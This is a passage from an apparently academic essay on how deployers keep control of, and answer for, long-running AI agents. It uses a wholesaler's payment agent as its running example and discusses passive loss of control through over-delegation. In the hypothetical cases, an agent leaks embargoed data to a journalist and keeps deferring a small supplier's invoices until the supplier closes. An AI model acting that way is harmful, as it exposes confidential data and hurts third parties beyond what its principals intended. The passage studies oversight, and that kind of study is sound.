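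Luck is harder to remove. Suppose two researchers write equally careful agendas and neither mentions embargoed data. A journalist asks one researcher's agent for some, and the agent sends it. Baum and colleagues accept that luck determines whose agent meets a case the agenda doesn't cover. The unlucky researcher has to answer for the leak, but she has an excuse if she could not reasonably have foreseen such a request. However, the omission will look obvious after the leak. If she has kept dated versions of the agenda, with her reasons for each change, other people can judge more fairly what she should have known.

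The method also takes a lot of time. At 30 items an hour for eight hours a day, the agent handles 1,200 items in a five-day week, and the researcher would need ten hours to read them at 30 seconds each. She could read a table of refusals by type of sender in a minute, but someone first has to think of counting students separately, and she may not have realised that this mattered. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* makes a similar point, that people studying gradual harm have to specify the bad outcome before they can look for it. The researcher may first hear of the problem from a student, so the method depends on students knowing whom to complain to and feeling free to do so.

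The proposal's most serious limit for companies is that it covers only a single human supervisor, not several who share the work. It also leaves out agents that negotiate with each other, so it helps with patterns, changing conditions and late errors, but much less with chains of agents.

The wholesaler could name its finance manager as the one supervisor, but she may have no say over what data the agent sees or which agents it hires, and company policy will set part of her agenda. She could end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. Van de Poel and Sand think that a person can reasonably take responsibility for something she doesn't yet control if she can expect to gain control of it soon. For instance, someone with no power over traffic lights might set out to make her street safer by running for the city council. But they think a task assigned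 by others becomes a person's moral responsibility only if she accepts it. The finance manager would have good reason to refuse unless the wholesaler gave her authority over the agent's access.

### Control as achieving one's goals

A rival account leaves responsibility out of its definition. According to Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, to be in control is to be able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest player doesn't control a lottery win, because no method achieves it reliably. This resembles Himmelreich's strict definition, but Chin and colleagues also describe what a person or organisation needs to stay in control over time:

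- It can set goals and change them.
- It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It has enough capacity to deal with what its surroundings bring, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called "requisite variety".
- The goals of those who work for it are sufficiently aligned with its own.

A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm, however powerful the heater is. A wholesaler that checks its accounts only every six weeks has a similar problem.

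Chin and colleagues also point out that one can control a goal without controlling the smaller goals that serve it. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without deciding how each driver drives. The wholesaler may likewise control whether it pays nearly all suppliers within 30 days, but not whether it pays a particular invoice on Tuesday.

The framework also explains how strict rules can backfire, because enforcing alignment often reduces capacity. An agent that may never change a payment date can't help a supplier whose bank has cut its credit.

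For long tasks, this account describes control better than Himmelreich's, because it includes noticing and correcting problems. But it doesn't specify which goals a deployer ought to have. A wholesaler that wants to pay small suppliers as late as the law allows, and always does, has control with respect to that goal even if the suppliers go bankrupt. A deployer can also gain control by setting an easier goal. If its agent gets 1% of payments wrong, the wholesaler can reliably keep errors below 5%, but not below 0.5%. Meeting its own target won't satisfy a supplier whose payment is missing.

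### Gaining control by giving it up

Ezio Di Nucci argues in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". Software controls cars and many other things better than people do, so people who care about control should leave these things to software. But doing so also increases their risk of losing control.

Suppose the wholesaler's clerks used to get 2% of payments wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong. Handing over all 400 payments then reduces the expected errors from 8 a night to 4. Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, distinguishes "process control" from "outcome control". In these terms, the wholesaler gives up control over how each payment is made but gains control over how many go wrong. Di Nucci describes successful delegation as "not having to do any direct controlling while remaining in control".

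The wholesaler may lose control of the outcome later. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people who delegate routine work can concentrate on harder tasks, but may begin to accept the results without caring how the AI produced them. This can happen without the AI resisting anyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report on "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust AI or face competitive pressure. The wholesaler could guard against this by having its staff make the payments without the agent one night a month. If they can no longer do it, the wholesaler depends on the agent too much to switch it off, even though the agent's error rate is lower than ever.

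Taking back direct control doesn't always solve the problem. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that returning operational control to drivers raises safety concerns and may still not give them the kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

### One best account or three questions

The reasons-responsive account has the strongest case for use as the single account for long tasks. As a task gets longer, the deployer's instructions go out of date, and more depends on how the agent acts in situations that nobody described. But used alone, this account would excuse a deployer whose agent ignored the deployer's reasons. The other accounts avoid this problem, but the counterfactual account can't distinguish between agents with the same error rate, and tracing depends on another account of control.

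The accounts are useful for different questions. The counterfactual account helps determine what risk the deployer imposed by comparing what would happen under each choice open to the deployer. The reasons-responsive account helps determine whether the system is fit to be left alone. Tracing and strict answerability together identify who must answer for what happened.

Van de Poel and Sand give some support to this division, because they find that different kinds of responsibility require different kinds of control. Blame requires guidance control, but a demand for an explanation requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person was in control. If someone suddenly slaps you, you can fairly ask why, even if they turn out to have a condition that causes such movements. A duty to repair a harm may not require any past control over it.

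This also weakens the responsibility-gap argument, in which responsibility is a single thing that requires one kind of control. Even if nobody had the control that blame requires, a supplier could still demand an explanation from the wholesaler.

Dividing up the questions doesn't settle whether Himmelreich or Fischer is right about blame. Both want to know what control responsibility requires, and their accounts differ about the finance manager whose agent a scheduler would have started anyway. But a deployer makes most of its decisions before there is anyone to blame, and for those it needs answers to all three questions.

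The answer to the first question also depends on the second, and more so the longer and more open-ended the task is. An agent that can only pay listed suppliers, up to a nightly total, may be fit to be left alone even if its judgment is mediocre. On a six-week task that involves email and other agents, the wholesaler can't list everything that might happen, so it can't estimate the risk without knowing how the agent responds to reasons.

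Suppose the six weeks end with lower borrowing costs and every payment correct, but one small supplier has closed. The agent had put off that supplier's invoices four times, each time for a reason that made sense that day. The agent was not fit to be left alone for so long, because it never added up the delays, though the wholesaler may conclude that the task went well if it considers only the average risk. If the finance manager accepted responsibility for the suppliers and could have scheduled a review, she has to explain to the supplier's owner why nobody looked at the account for six weeks.
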